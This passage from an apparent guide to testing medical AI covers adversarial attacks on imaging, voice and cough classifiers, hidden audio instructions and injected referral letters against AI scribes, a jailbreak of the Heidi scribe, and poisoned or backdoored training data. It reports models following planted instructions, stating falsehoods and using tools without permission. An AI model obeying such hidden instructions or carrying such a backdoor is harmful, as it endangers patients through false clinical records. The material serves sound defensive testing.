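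Testers should run each version several times, each in a new conversation, and count a lesion as detected only if the model finds it in most runs on the original. The attack success rate is the share of detected lesions that the model no longer reports under attack. For healthy images, testers should count new false alarms the same way.

Next, testers should ask the model in a separate conversation to copy out any writing in the image. If it can't, they should make the text larger or clearer before concluding that the model resists the attack. They should also ask it to describe the area around the lesion. A model that describes a mass but reports a healthy liver has probably followed the planted instruction. Testers should record whether the answer mentions the planted text, because that could alert a clinician. Clusmann and colleagues counted an answer as harmless if it said that the model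 had ignored a lesion as instructed.

Testers should send the files through the whole product, because resizing and cropping determine whether the encoder can read the text in them. They should try the text at several sizes, contrasts and positions, including on the lesion and at the edge of the picture, and ask clinicians who do not know about the attack whether they notice anything unusual. For video, they should compare text shown in a single frame with text shown for longer. If an attacker could alter both the image and the accompanying note, testers should try attacks on each alone and then on both together.

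## Testing classifiers of voice, cough and heart sounds

Some medical classifiers use sound to detect Parkinson's disease in speech, pneumonia in a cough, wheezes in breathing or a faulty valve in a heartbeat. An attacker may be able to alter a recording in ways a listener can't hear, and a clinician can't always check the classifier's answer by ear. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) cites a screening study of older adults without symptoms, in which experienced practitioners with stethoscopes detected only 44% of significant valve disease.

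### From a recording to an answer

A digital recording is a list of numbers called a *waveform*. Each number gives the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. Speech is commonly recorded at 16,000 numbers a second, so one minute of sound contains 960,000.

Many classifiers first convert the waveform to a *spectrogram*, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The software cuts the recording into short frames, often about 10 milliseconds long, and calculates the strength of each frequency in each one. It then usually takes the logarithm of these strengths, because loud and quiet sounds can differ by a factor of thousands. Half a second of speech becomes a grid of about 50 columns (frames) and 81 rows (frequencies). A *mel* spectrogram also merges the rows into bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing does.

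A spectrogram can go into the same networks that process photographs. *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* (Al Tawil, Bin Sheeha and Aburub, 2026) compares five networks, including ResNet-50, the design that Finlayson and colleagues attacked with altered X-rays.

Other classifiers use a *learned embedding*, a list of numbers that a large network produces from the waveform. One such network, wav2vec2, learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. Its base version produces 768 numbers for each moment of speech. A developer can average these over a recording and train a small classifier on the averages.

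An attacker can change the waveform, the features calculated from it, or the sound in the room. A patient who uploads a phone recording already has access to the waveform. Changing the features directly is much harder, because the product calculates them itself. An attacker who plays sound in the room needs no access to software, but the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all distort the sound.

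An attacker who alters a recording's features must then convert them back into sound, and the conversion can degrade the audio more than the attack does. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2018) rebuilt speech from a compact set of features without attacking it, and their ten listeners judged only 6% of the clips natural. When the researchers attacked the waveform directly, the listeners judged every clip natural. An experiment that alters only spectrograms therefore doesn't show that an attacker could produce a convincing recording.

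### Measuring the added sound

Image tests limit the change to each pixel. Audio tests usually limit the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), which compares the average amplitude of the recording with that of the sound added to it:

SNR in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(amplitude of recording ÷ amplitude of added sound)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a fainter attack, because every additional 20 dB divides the added sound's amplitude by ten. The added sound has a tenth of the recording's amplitude at 20 dB, a hundredth at 40 dB and a thousandth at 60 dB.

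The SNR is an average over the whole recording, so a hiss that speech covers may still be audible in a pause. Testers therefore need to have people listen to the recordings as well as measure the SNR.

As with images, saving the file can erase a very faint perturbation. An ordinary 16-bit audio file has 32,768 steps between silence and full volume. If the speech averages a tenth of full volume, a perturbation 60 dB quieter than the speech is about three steps high. At 80 dB quieter, it is a third of a step, so rounding removes it.

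### Early attacks on speech traits

Gong and Poellabauer attacked networks that recognise a speaker's emotion, gender or identity from six-second clips. They computed the perturbations on one network and also tried them on another. The error rate for telling angry speech from sad speech rose from 15% to 42.5% on the first network and from 16% to 48% on the second, compared with 50% for random guessing.

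The transferred attack did more damage than the direct one on all three tasks. This is unusual and suggests that the attack, which took only two gradient steps, was far from full strength. The researchers also played listeners clips with equally loud random noise, but did not report how the networks classified them. Random noise may therefore explain some of the errors.

Gong and Poellabauer found a problem with attacking *recurrent* networks, which process a recording in order and carry a summary forward. By the end of a long clip, the summary retains little of the early sounds. The gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 of 96,000 values, so an attack would have altered little except the end of the clip. A tester who did not notice this could mistake a failed attack for a robust classifier. Gong and Poellabauer avoided the problem by computing the attack on a similar network without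 the recurrent part.

### Parkinson's disease in speech

*Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Automatic Pathological Speech Detection Approaches* (Amiri and Kodrasi, 2024) is probably the most thorough test of medical audio classifiers. It used Spanish recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 without it, averaging 55 seconds per person. A small convolutional network working from spectrograms classified 76.6% of the speakers correctly, and a classifier built on wav2vec2 got 82.6% right.

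The researchers then attacked the waveforms with ten steps of PGD, using the classifiers' own weights. The wav2vec2 classifier was somewhat more robust, but at 60 dB both were less accurate than guessing. The changes at that level were imperceptible according to four software measures of speech quality. No people listened to the recordings, so the claim that the attack is inaudible still needs checking.

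Training with background noise gave no protection. Amiri and Kodrasi retrained the spectrogram network on speech mixed with six kinds of noise, including café and kitchen noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB. Accuracy was between 65% and 71% on test speech with the same noise. It fell to between 0.2% and 3.4% under attack at a ratio of 60 dB, although the perturbation was more than 150 times fainter than the training noise. The 0.2% figure is one correct answer in 500, from 100 speakers in each of five training runs.

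*Cough Audio Recognition for Early Detection of Respiratory Diseases* (2026) reports that its classifier lost little accuracy at different noise levels, and calls this robustness. As with noisy scans, accuracy under noise does not show that the classifier can resist an attack.

Adversarial training did not help much either. Amiri and Kodrasi trained the spectrogram network on recordings attacked at 60 dB, then attacked the retrained network. It was more accurate under attack than the original, but its accuracy was still very low, and it became less accurate on clean speech. They suggest that wrong labels, underpowered models or small datasets could be responsible. They lacked the computing power to retrain the wav2vec2 classifier, so they tested adversarial training on only one small network, trained on about 80 speakers at a time.

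The perturbations were strongest at high frequencies, although speech has most of its energy at low ones. Amiri and Kodrasi take this as evidence that the classifiers learned irrelevant features from high-frequency sound. For the spectrogram network, the logarithm could also explain the pattern. Adding a small amount to a loud frequency barely changes its logarithm, but the same addition to a nearly silent one can change it a great deal. An attack would then favour the quiet frequencies even if the network used the whole spectrum evenly.

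That explanation does not apply directly to wav2vec2, which takes the waveform as input. To investigate, a tester could filter out the high frequencies, retrain the classifier and attack it again. If accuracy on clean speech did not fall, the classifier did not need those frequencies and the developer could remove them.

### Changes that need no gradient

Free audio software can shift the pitch of a voice or add a steady tone. Raising the pitch by a semitone turns a voice of 200 hertz into one of about 212 hertz but does not remove a tremor, so the diagnosis should stay the same. A steady tone puts all its energy into one narrow band of the spectrogram, so even a faint one can stand out where the voice is almost silent. These changes are worth trying first, because an attacker who can fool the classifier with a pitch shift has no need to compute an adversarial perturbation.

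Recording conditions can also change a classifier's answer. *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* (2024) describes how a classifier can learn differences in background noise between patients and healthy speakers instead of signs of disease. Someone who knew a product had this fault could get the answer they wanted by recording in a different room. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) found a related weakness in three kinds of depression detection model, which relied on the speaker's identity, so their accuracy may drop on people who were not in the training data.

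Voice classifiers could attract attackers who want a false positive. An insurer could use a false finding of a voice disorder to refuse cover or raise a premium, and an employer who screens applicants for depression could use one to justify a rejection. Either might handle the recording before the classifier receives it. The attack makes more sense when an independent service issues the result, because an insurer or employer that runs the software could simply misreport its output. The speaker may instead want a false negative, for example to hide an illness from a future employer.

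### Coughs, breathing and heart sounds

Evidence on other body sounds is much weaker. Shinde and colleagues illustrate an attack with a single example, in which an added frequency changes a classifier's answer from a normal cough to bronchitis. They found very few studies on protecting audio systems.

*Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) applied repeated steps of FGSM to spectrograms of breathing. The data covered 6,898 breathing cycles from 126 people, labelled for crackles and wheezes. The study used the attack to sort recordings, treating those that kept their predicted label through many steps as typical and those that changed label after one step as unusual. This can help a doctor understand a classifier's mistakes, but it doesn't test security, and the study reports no robust accuracy.

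The breathing classifiers were also poor before any attack, so an attack success rate on them would mean little. Their highest average of sensitivity and specificity was 52.9%, and a program that called every breathing cycle normal would score 50%.

Uneven data can mislead testers of cough classifiers in a similar way. In the four datasets behind *CoughSense* (2026), which sorts coughs into five groups, healthy people outnumber pneumonia cases by 19 to 1. Early versions of the model answered "healthy" for every cough and still scored 68%. No attack could change that answer, so their robust accuracy would also be 68%. Testers should report how many cases of each disease the classifier detects before and after the attack.

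There seem to be no published attacks on heart-sound classifiers, or on classifiers that detect depression from speech. The closest heart research uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record electrical activity, not sound. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports that an attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the ECGs that a network had classified correctly. Clinicians compared 250 pairs of original and altered ECGs and, on average, put both ECGs in the same class for 246.5 pairs.

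A physical attack succeeded much less often. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) built a signal generator that injected perturbations into the readings of a real ECG sensor. It changed the diagnosis in only three to five of 40 attempts. The two experiments used different set-ups, so the gap only roughly indicates how much less effective attacks are outside the computer.

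Results from one kind of signal may not apply to another. *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models* found that models reading ECGs and brain waves were most vulnerable below 5 hertz, whereas the attacks on Parkinson's classifiers concentrated on high frequencies.

### What survives a real channel

Phones, file formats and rooms alter sound. Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, measured how well attacks survive these changes. They attacked five classifiers of everyday sounds, such as keys jangling and musical instruments, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 50 to 56 dB, then processed the attacked recordings and classified them again. The remaining attacked recordings in the table received a third label, neither the correct one nor the attacker's.

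| Processing | Attacker's label remained | Correct label returned | Clean recordings that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kbps | 91.6% | 8.3% | 100% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 83.7% | 15.7% | 99.9% |
| MP3, 48 kbps | 45.0% | 50.2% | 94.0% |
| Resampled to 16 kHz | 42.4% | 47.9% | 85.8% |
| Resampled to 8 kHz | 27.9% | 41.7% | 55.4% |
| White noise at 60 dB | 81.0% | 17.6% | 99.8% |
| White noise at 40 dB | 31.7% | 63.7% | 97.9% |
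| White noise at 20 dB | 3.4% | 73.7% | 86.7% |
| Simulated echo of a large hall | 4.1% | 67.1% | 82.9% |

Good-quality MP3 compression left most attacks working, while the hall's echo stopped nearly all of them. Resampling to 8 kHz, the traditional rate for phone calls, also stopped most attacks, but it changed the classifier's answer for 45% of clean recordings.

These attacks were designed to make the smallest change that worked, not to survive processing. Subramanian and colleagues note that an attacker could add considerably more noise before people noticed. An attacker could also account for the echo or compression when calculating the change, as Wang and colleagues did with the blurring filter for pathology images. The table therefore shows only how processing affects attacks that don't account for it, and doesn't justify relying on added noise as a defence.

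*Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) found that attacks on everyday sounds also transferred poorly, with only a small percentage working on a model other than the one they were made for.

Another approach is to alter the recording in roughly the way a different microphone or room would, which sounds more natural than adding noise. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), make each frequency band slightly louder or quieter by an amount that stays constant throughout the recording. With a limit of 0.2, for example, each band's value can rise or fall by up to 20%.

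The attack adapts PGD by adding up the signs of the gradient over time for each band, then moving the band's volume in the direction that raises the loss. It adjusts only 64 or 128 numbers, one per band, whereas an ordinary attack can change every value in the spectrogram. Even so, with small limits on the changes, it greatly reduced the accuracy of two modern networks on environmental sounds, spoken words and musical instruments. The computed filters reduced accuracy more than random ones in five of the six combinations of network and dataset.

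A filter attack seems more likely than faint noise to still work after the sound passes through a phone or a room, but Dettmer and colleagues applied it only in software. A real microphone would also filter the sound, which could strengthen the attack or cancel it.

Adversarial training worked better here than it did for Parkinson's speech. It clearly raised accuracy under attack on all three datasets, but slightly lowered it on clean sounds and took up to ten times as long to train. One likely reason it worked better is that a filter gives the attacker far fewer numbers to adjust. Dataset size may matter too, because attacks remained most successful on the smallest dataset, which had 1,200 training recordings.

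### Tests that are still missing

A January 2025 review, *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders*, cites only Amiri and Kodrasi's experiment on adversarial attacks against detectors of disordered speech. That experiment tested research models on 100 speakers of one language and gave the attacker access to the models' weights. None of the experiments on voices, coughs or breathing described here played the altered sound through a loudspeaker, sent it over a phone line or tested a commercial product.

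A hospital or vendor can fill some of these gaps itself:

- **Playback.** Play the original and the attacked recording through the same loudspeaker, and record both on the phones that patients use. Count an attack as successful only if the replayed original still gets the right answer, since otherwise the room may have caused the error.
- **Phone compression.** Send both versions through the call or app that the service uses. Then let the attacker include that processing in the calculation and try again.
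- **Noise removal.** Leave any noise-removal software switched on. It is often a neural network too, and *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to test such networks against attack.
- **Controls.** Repeat the test with random noise at the same SNR and with randomly chosen filters.
- **More speakers.** Testing about 400 speakers instead of 100 would halve the margin of error, to about five percentage points. All of them should be people whose voices the developer did not use in training.
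- **Listeners.** Ask clinicians who do not know which recordings are altered whether they hear anything odd, and whether they would change the diagnosis.

Few attacks on everyday sounds transferred to other models, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a commercial product is safe. A tester without the product's weights should ask the vendor to run the white-box test and share the settings it used.

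## Testing medical speech recognition and AI scribes

An attacker can target an AI scribe's transcription or its drafting of the note, and an error in the transcript usually carries over into the note.

### From microphone to note

Speech recognition software transcribes a recorded consultation and labels who said what. A language model then drafts the note from the transcript, usually in a format that separates what the patient reported from what the clinician found. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that a mistake about who was speaking can turn a patient's complaint into a clinical finding. The language model usually receives only the text, so it can't check a doubtful word against the recording.

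Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, give examples of how small errors in a noisy recording change the note.

| What the patient said | Transcript | Effect on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't see a larger circular rash | The "don't" is missing | Reports a rash that the patient denied |
| Can climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless | Three or four steps | Makes mild breathlessness look severe |
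| Intense pain for two hours | Two days | Makes an urgent problem look less urgent |

The usual measure of a transcript's quality, *word error rate*, hides such errors. It is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. A 12-minute consultation might contain about 1,700 words, so losing one "not" raises the word error rate by only 0.06 percentage points, the same as losing an "um".

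Whether an error reaches the note depends partly on how often the conversation repeats the fact. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* (Latif, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) gave language models transcripts with added errors and had them write notes. Repetition in the conversation often made up for the errors, with a recovery rate of 38.6%. Reversed negations and mix-ups between medical words that sound alike were more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation corrected them. An attacker may therefore have to alter every mention of a drug the patient discusses at length, but only one word about an allergy mentioned once.

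Latif and colleagues also compared eight note generators without focusing on attacks. The generators omitted 8.5% to 24.0% of the facts and contradicted 6.2% to 7.9%.

### Targeted attacks on speech recognition

In a targeted attack on a speech recogniser f, the attacker chooses the sentence t that will appear in the transcript. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) writes this for a recording x as:

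f(x′) = t, with the distance between x and x′ below ε

The attacker can use the same gradient method as for images, but lowers the loss for the sentence they want transcribed instead of raising it for the correct one. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a patient who asks for help but is transcribed as saying that all is well.

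Testers should count the errors that an untargeted attack adds to a scribe's transcript and judge their clinical effect. Counting any wrong transcript as a successful attack is almost useless, because long transcripts nearly always contain errors even without an attack. Untargeted attacks matter because someone who wants to keep a warning or complaint out of the record only has to make the speech unintelligible to the software.

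Early attacks by Carlini and Wagner limited how much each value in the waveform could change. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) describes how Qin and colleagues later hid the added sound under louder parts of the recording. The same paper uses perturbations to protect patients by stopping an eavesdropper's software from transcribing recordings that a clinician shares.

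A live consultation is much harder to attack than an audio file. The room distorts the sound, and the strongest attacks compute a separate perturbation for each recording, as *TransferBreaker* (2026) explains. An attacker can't do this for words that nobody has spoken yet. They could prepare a universal perturbation, which is designed to work on any speech, but it would usually work less well on any one sentence. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a benchmark for speech recognisers, includes both recording-specific and universal perturbations.

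The risk is greater if a service accepts uploaded recordings, because the attacker has the whole file and as much time as they need. If the product uses a public recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper, the attacker also has the model's weights.

### AudioHijack: instructions hidden in ordinary audio

Some newer language models take sound directly, without a separate transcript. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce AudioHijack, an attack on these models, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They did not test any medical product.

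The attacker alters a recording that someone else will give to the model, but can't see or change the user's request. A program adjusts the recording until the model begins its answer with text the attacker chose. The model then tends to continue as if the user had asked for that text. To make the attack work with unknown requests, Chen and colleagues used 100 requests to compute each recording and 100 others to test it. They also disguised the change as a slight echo.

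The attack worked on 13 open models, with average success rates of 79% to 96% across six types of misbehaviour, such as stating falsehoods or using tools without permission. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to attack. Recordings made on open models also worked on three commercial voice agents. They made Microsoft's agent state falsehoods 83% of the time, and two Mistral agents 55% and 37% of the time. The researchers sent these agents only recordings that had already worked on an open model, as a real attacker probably would. But all three agents were closely related to the open models, so the results are weak evidence about unrelated products.

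Consultations are longer than the 15-second clips in most of these tests. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording, the attack succeeded 58% of the time, and altering 30 seconds raised this to 89%. Computing the 15-second attack for a recording of that length took 107 minutes on two graphics cards, so an attacker would have to prepare it in advance.

The claim that people would not notice the change needs checking, because the experiments involved no human listeners. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 dB compares the attacked recording with a copy that already had an echo, so it doesn't count the echo.

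Adding a warning and examples to the prompt did little against most types of attack, and asking the model to review its own answer caught only 28% of attacks. A detector that examined the model's internal attention caught 93%, but only 69% when the attacker adapted to it. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft said that developers can add safeguards to their own applications, while Mistral did not respond.

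A tester should find out whether the scribe's language model receives sound or only text. If it receives only text, a hidden instruction has to appear as words in the transcript, where a clinician or a filter could find it. If it receives sound, the instruction may not appear in the transcript at all. The tester should also try attacks played through the air, which Chen and colleagues did not do. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) reports that ordinary loudspeakers can carry hidden near-ultrasonic commands to speech-driven language models, including commercial ones.

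### How little noise it takes

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how easily noise can make a scribe fail, even when nobody designed the noise as an attack.

The researchers used 272 simulated consultations from five specialties, about 52 hours of audio. They mixed each recording with either steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic or recordings of other people speaking. Whisper transcribed the mixed audio, and a large Qwen model turned the transcript into a structured note with a triage level. The researchers kept the Qwen model's settings the same, so differences in the notes came from the transcripts.

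GPT-5.2 scored each note from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. A note counted as unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, for example because it omitted a warning sign or gave a wrong dose. The table shows the share of unsafe notes.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Steady noise | Background speech |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 15 dB | 27.2% | 66.9% |
| 10 dB | 25.7% | 78.7% |
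| 5 dB | 40.4% | 91.5% |
| 5 dB, with an evidence check | 33.5% | 71.0% |

Steady noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, or about a sixth of the amplitude of the speech, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points (from 16.54% to 17.25%), or about 12 words per consultation. But the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74.

Lost negations seem to explain little of that increase. The number of consultations with at least one negation error rose only from 52 to 55 at 15 dB, although it reached 108 at 5 dB. Other errors, such as wrong numbers and times, may have mattered more. Jiang and colleagues did not test harmless changes to the transcript, so it is unclear how much the notes vary with any change of wording.

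At 15 dB of steady noise, the triage level matched the level from the clean recording in 93% of consultations, so a tester who checked only the triage level would have missed most of the damage.

Background speech did more harm because it can add medical facts to a transcript. In one example, it added a question about blood in the stool and a statement about taking metformin, a diabetes drug, to the transcript of a patient with ankle pain.

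The exact percentages depend on GPT-5.2, which also drafted the list of facts before physicians corrected it. Clinicians did not grade the notes. The experiment used only one speech recogniser and one language model, so a commercial scribe could do better or worse.

Jiang and colleagues then tested an evidence check at 5 dB. The language model had to attach an exact quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant entry. In a second step, the same model removed unsupported content. Ordinary software then discarded any quotation that did not appear word for word in the transcript and left high-stakes fields blank if no evidence remained.

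The check prevented about a fifth of the unsafe notes with background speech and a sixth of those with steady noise. It can remove details that the language model invented, but not errors already in the transcript. If someone in the room falsely says that the patient takes metformin, the false entry passes the check because its quotation matches the transcript.

### What an attacker could add

The background speech in this experiment was unrelated to the patient. An attacker could instead play a quiet recording that mentions a drug or a symptom, or cough over the word "not". Neither method requires a computed perturbation, but people in the room might notice either one.

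An attacker cannot simply combine the strengths of these experiments. The noise worked without knowledge of the recogniser, but it was audible and its effects were unpredictable. Computed attacks can make a recogniser output a chosen sentence with a much fainter change to the audio, but they usually need the model's weights and a recording to alter. There seems to be no published test of a computed audio attack on a commercial scribe, so nobody can give a reliable success rate.

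### Attacks through imported documents

Scribes that import documents can also be vulnerable to prompt injection that uses no sound. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes such a weakness in a scribe that documents visits for more than two million patients a week. HiddenLayer sells AI security products and is reporting its own research.

HiddenLayer says a researcher noticed the scribe during a medical appointment in autumn 2025, and its team found the weakness within two hours. An attacker could hide instructions in a referral letter or other record that a clinician would then import. The scribe's language model followed the instructions and produced text that exploited a flaw in the PDF-generating software. The company reports that this exposed passwords, connections to hospital record systems and two weeks of consultation transcripts.

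HiddenLayer does not name the scribe's maker, include a reply from the maker or say whether the flaw was fixed. There seems to be no public response elsewhere. Although the title uses the word "breach", HiddenLayer reports no criminal use of the flaw and no harm to patients. The method is plausible, but outsiders can't check the details.

HiddenLayer adds that the maker held several common security and privacy certifications, none of which requires testing for prompt injection. A hospital should therefore ask for prompt injection test results as well as the certificates.

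Green reports in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* that the security company Mindgard used typed prompts to make the Heidi scribe rewrite its own standing instructions, after which it gave diagnoses and dangerous advice. Heidi's head of security replied that a user had to do this deliberately in their own session, that it harmed nobody, and that the company had already found and fixed the problem. Health New Zealand, whose emergency departments use Heidi, called it a minor issue confined to the test session. A hidden instruction in a referral letter is more serious, because it could affect a clinician who did nothing unusual.

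### How to run the test

A test needs a baseline, because scribes make many errors even without an attack. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes reported physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. Biro (2025) found errors, most often omissions, in 31 of 44 draft notes from two scribes.

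The procedure below measures changes in clinical meaning as well as wrong words. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Write about 100 consultations with clinicians, and list the facts that the note must get right. Include denied symptoms, doses with units, times and allergies. Mention some facts once and others several times. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) found that wrong medication names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of safety-related feedback at one health system, so these deserve extra cases.
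2. Record people with different accents and speech patterns. *Perspective*, an article on auditing scribes, warns that transcription errors fall disproportionately on some groups, including patients with speech disorders.
3. Play the recordings in a real consulting room through the microphone that clinicians use. Run the clean version at least twice to see how much the notes vary by themselves. Then add steady noise, and separately add background speech with no medical content.
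4. Add the attacks that the threat model allows. These might include a false statement from a companion, a quiet recording that names a drug, or a sound that covers one important word. If the product accepts files, test computed perturbations too. If it imports documents, plant instructions in a referral letter.
5. Calculate the word error rate, but also have two clinicians compare what the patient said with the transcript. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked whether an error would change a reader's understanding of the patient's condition. Clinicians answered 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact and 2 for significant impact.
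6. Check every listed fact in the note. Record whether it is correct, wrong, missing or attributed to the wrong person, and whether the note contains anything that nobody said. The clinicians should not know which recordings contained an attack.
7. For each wrong fact, check whether the transcript was already wrong. If it was, the recogniser needs attention. If not, the language model introduced the error.

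Clinicians need to discuss difficult cases before settling on a score. In Ellis and colleagues' study, two clinicians initially agreed on 79% of 298 examples and disagreed mostly about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. A language model trained on their final scores scored 45 of 50 test cases correctly. That is accurate enough to help sort a large batch, but a test on 50 cases is too small to justify replacing clinicians on the most dangerous errors.

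Testers should score notes against the script or a checked transcript, not against a clinician's note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found an average of 7 to 11 material discrepancies per note between the reference notes in two public datasets and the matching transcripts. Latif and colleagues found that the transcript supported 92% of the content that had seemed invented when they compared it only with clinicians' notes.

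The scoring rules must also stay the same across all versions. In a test by Fox and colleagues, a language model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of possible errors when given strict instructions and 79.0% of the same sample when given lenient ones. A vendor could therefore make a scribe look much safer by changing the grader's instructions.

The report should give the word error rate, the share of transcripts with a significant change in meaning, and the share of unsafe notes for each condition. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends reporting correctness, completeness and safety separately. Separate scores matter for defences such as the evidence check, which can make a note safer but less complete by leaving things out. The test date may be the only record of the product version, since Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products.

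## Checking training data for poisoning and hidden triggers

Poisoning puts a fault into a model before a hospital installs it. A tester who has only the finished model may never find the fault, so testing should also cover the training data.

### How poisoning works

The simplest method is *label flipping*, in which the attacker changes the label on a scan or note but leaves the scan or note alone. Its effect depends on how many similar cases keep their correct labels. The training loss is lowest when the network's probability for "malignant" equals the share of similar cases that carry that label. If a training set contains photographs of 1,000 melanomas and the attacker relabels 200 of them as benign at random, the network learns to give a typical melanoma an 80% probability of being malignant, and still reports it. If all 200 belong to a rare type with only 250 examples, the probability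 for that type falls to 20% and the network misses it.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives those images the label the attacker wants the trigger to produce. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so their correct labels don't contradict this association, and the network still learns the ordinary task from them.

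False documents can also poison language models. During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who publishes false articles where a developer's software will collect them can make the model more likely to repeat their claims. True articles on the same subject counteract this effect, as correct labels counteract incorrect ones.

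### Why a poisoned model passes its tests

Suppose an insider slips 250 images with a trigger into a set of one million, and the developer holds out a random tenth for validation. About 25 of the 100,000 validation images then contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, so the validation software counts the network's answer as correct when it matches that label. A test set from another hospital would contain no triggers, so the network would perform normally on it.

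Flipped labels can go unnoticed in the same way. If the attacker flipped the labels for a rare type of melanoma before the developer split the data, the validation labels are wrong too. Even if the validation labels are correct, missing every case of a type that makes up 1% of the photographs lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### False medical articles in pretraining text

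Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. They had a commercial language model write false medical articles, mixed these into the text, and trained their own models on it. The models had 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. People then judged hundreds of passages that the clean and poisoned models wrote.

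Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens significantly increased harmful answers. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the study's figures. The 2,000 false articles about vaccines cost $5 to generate, replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, and raised harmful content by 4.8%. That figure is probably in percentage points, because a relative rise of that size, say from 20% to 21%, would be too small to detect in a few hundred passages. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of all answers at this level of poisoning contained incorrect information.

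The poisoned models matched the clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Models this small usually do little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores could not fall much. The benchmarks also used multiple-choice questions, so they did not test free text, where the harm appeared.

Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies, and none significantly reduced harmful answers. They told the model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions with answers. They caution that their models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a chatbot that has been.

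### How well the knowledge-graph screen works

Alber and colleagues also proposed checking a model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. GPT-4 first breaks an answer into three-part statements, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". A smaller network then matches each statement to the nearest terms in a graph called BIOS. The version used here has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships extracted from PubMed. If the graph doesn't contain that relationship, the screen treats the statement as false. A separate step reverses the verdict for negated statements, so "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph doesn't link the two.

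The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7%.

The supplement also reports an accuracy of 78.1%, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated. For every 100 harmful passages, the screen missed about 8 and raised about 23 false alarms. Those 31 errors were 21.9% of all passages, which implies about 140 passages, 40 of them harmless. The screen therefore flagged more than half of the harmless passages.

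The precision looks high only because most of the test passages were harmful. If 1% of 10,000 answers were harmful, a screen with the same error rates would catch 92 of the 100 harmful answers but also flag about 5,600 harmless ones, probably because it cannot distinguish a true statement missing from the graph from a false one. When Alber and colleagues used the sparser UMLS vocabulary instead of BIOS, recall rose to 94.5% but precision fell to 72.1%.

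### Manipulated research literature

The screen also depends on the literature behind the graph. *A Survey of Threats to Research Literature-dependent Medical AI Solutions* (Saini and Saxena, 2023) describes how fraudulent and unreviewed papers from pay-to-publish journals get into PubMed. Software extracts statements of the form "drug X treats disease Y" from PubMed records. Many medical AI tools draw on SemMedDB, a database of 96.3 million such statements.

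A false paper can therefore mislead a model and add the same falsehood to the graph meant to detect it. The risk is probably greatest for rare diseases, where a single paper may be much of the evidence. Saini and Saxena acknowledge that it is hard to measure how much false research has entered these databases or whether it has harmed patients. Alber and colleagues class PubMed as a part of The Pile that is safe from user-uploaded misinformation. PubMed is protected from anonymous web posts, but less so from someone willing to pay a journal to publish false research.

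### Fine-tuning on patient notes

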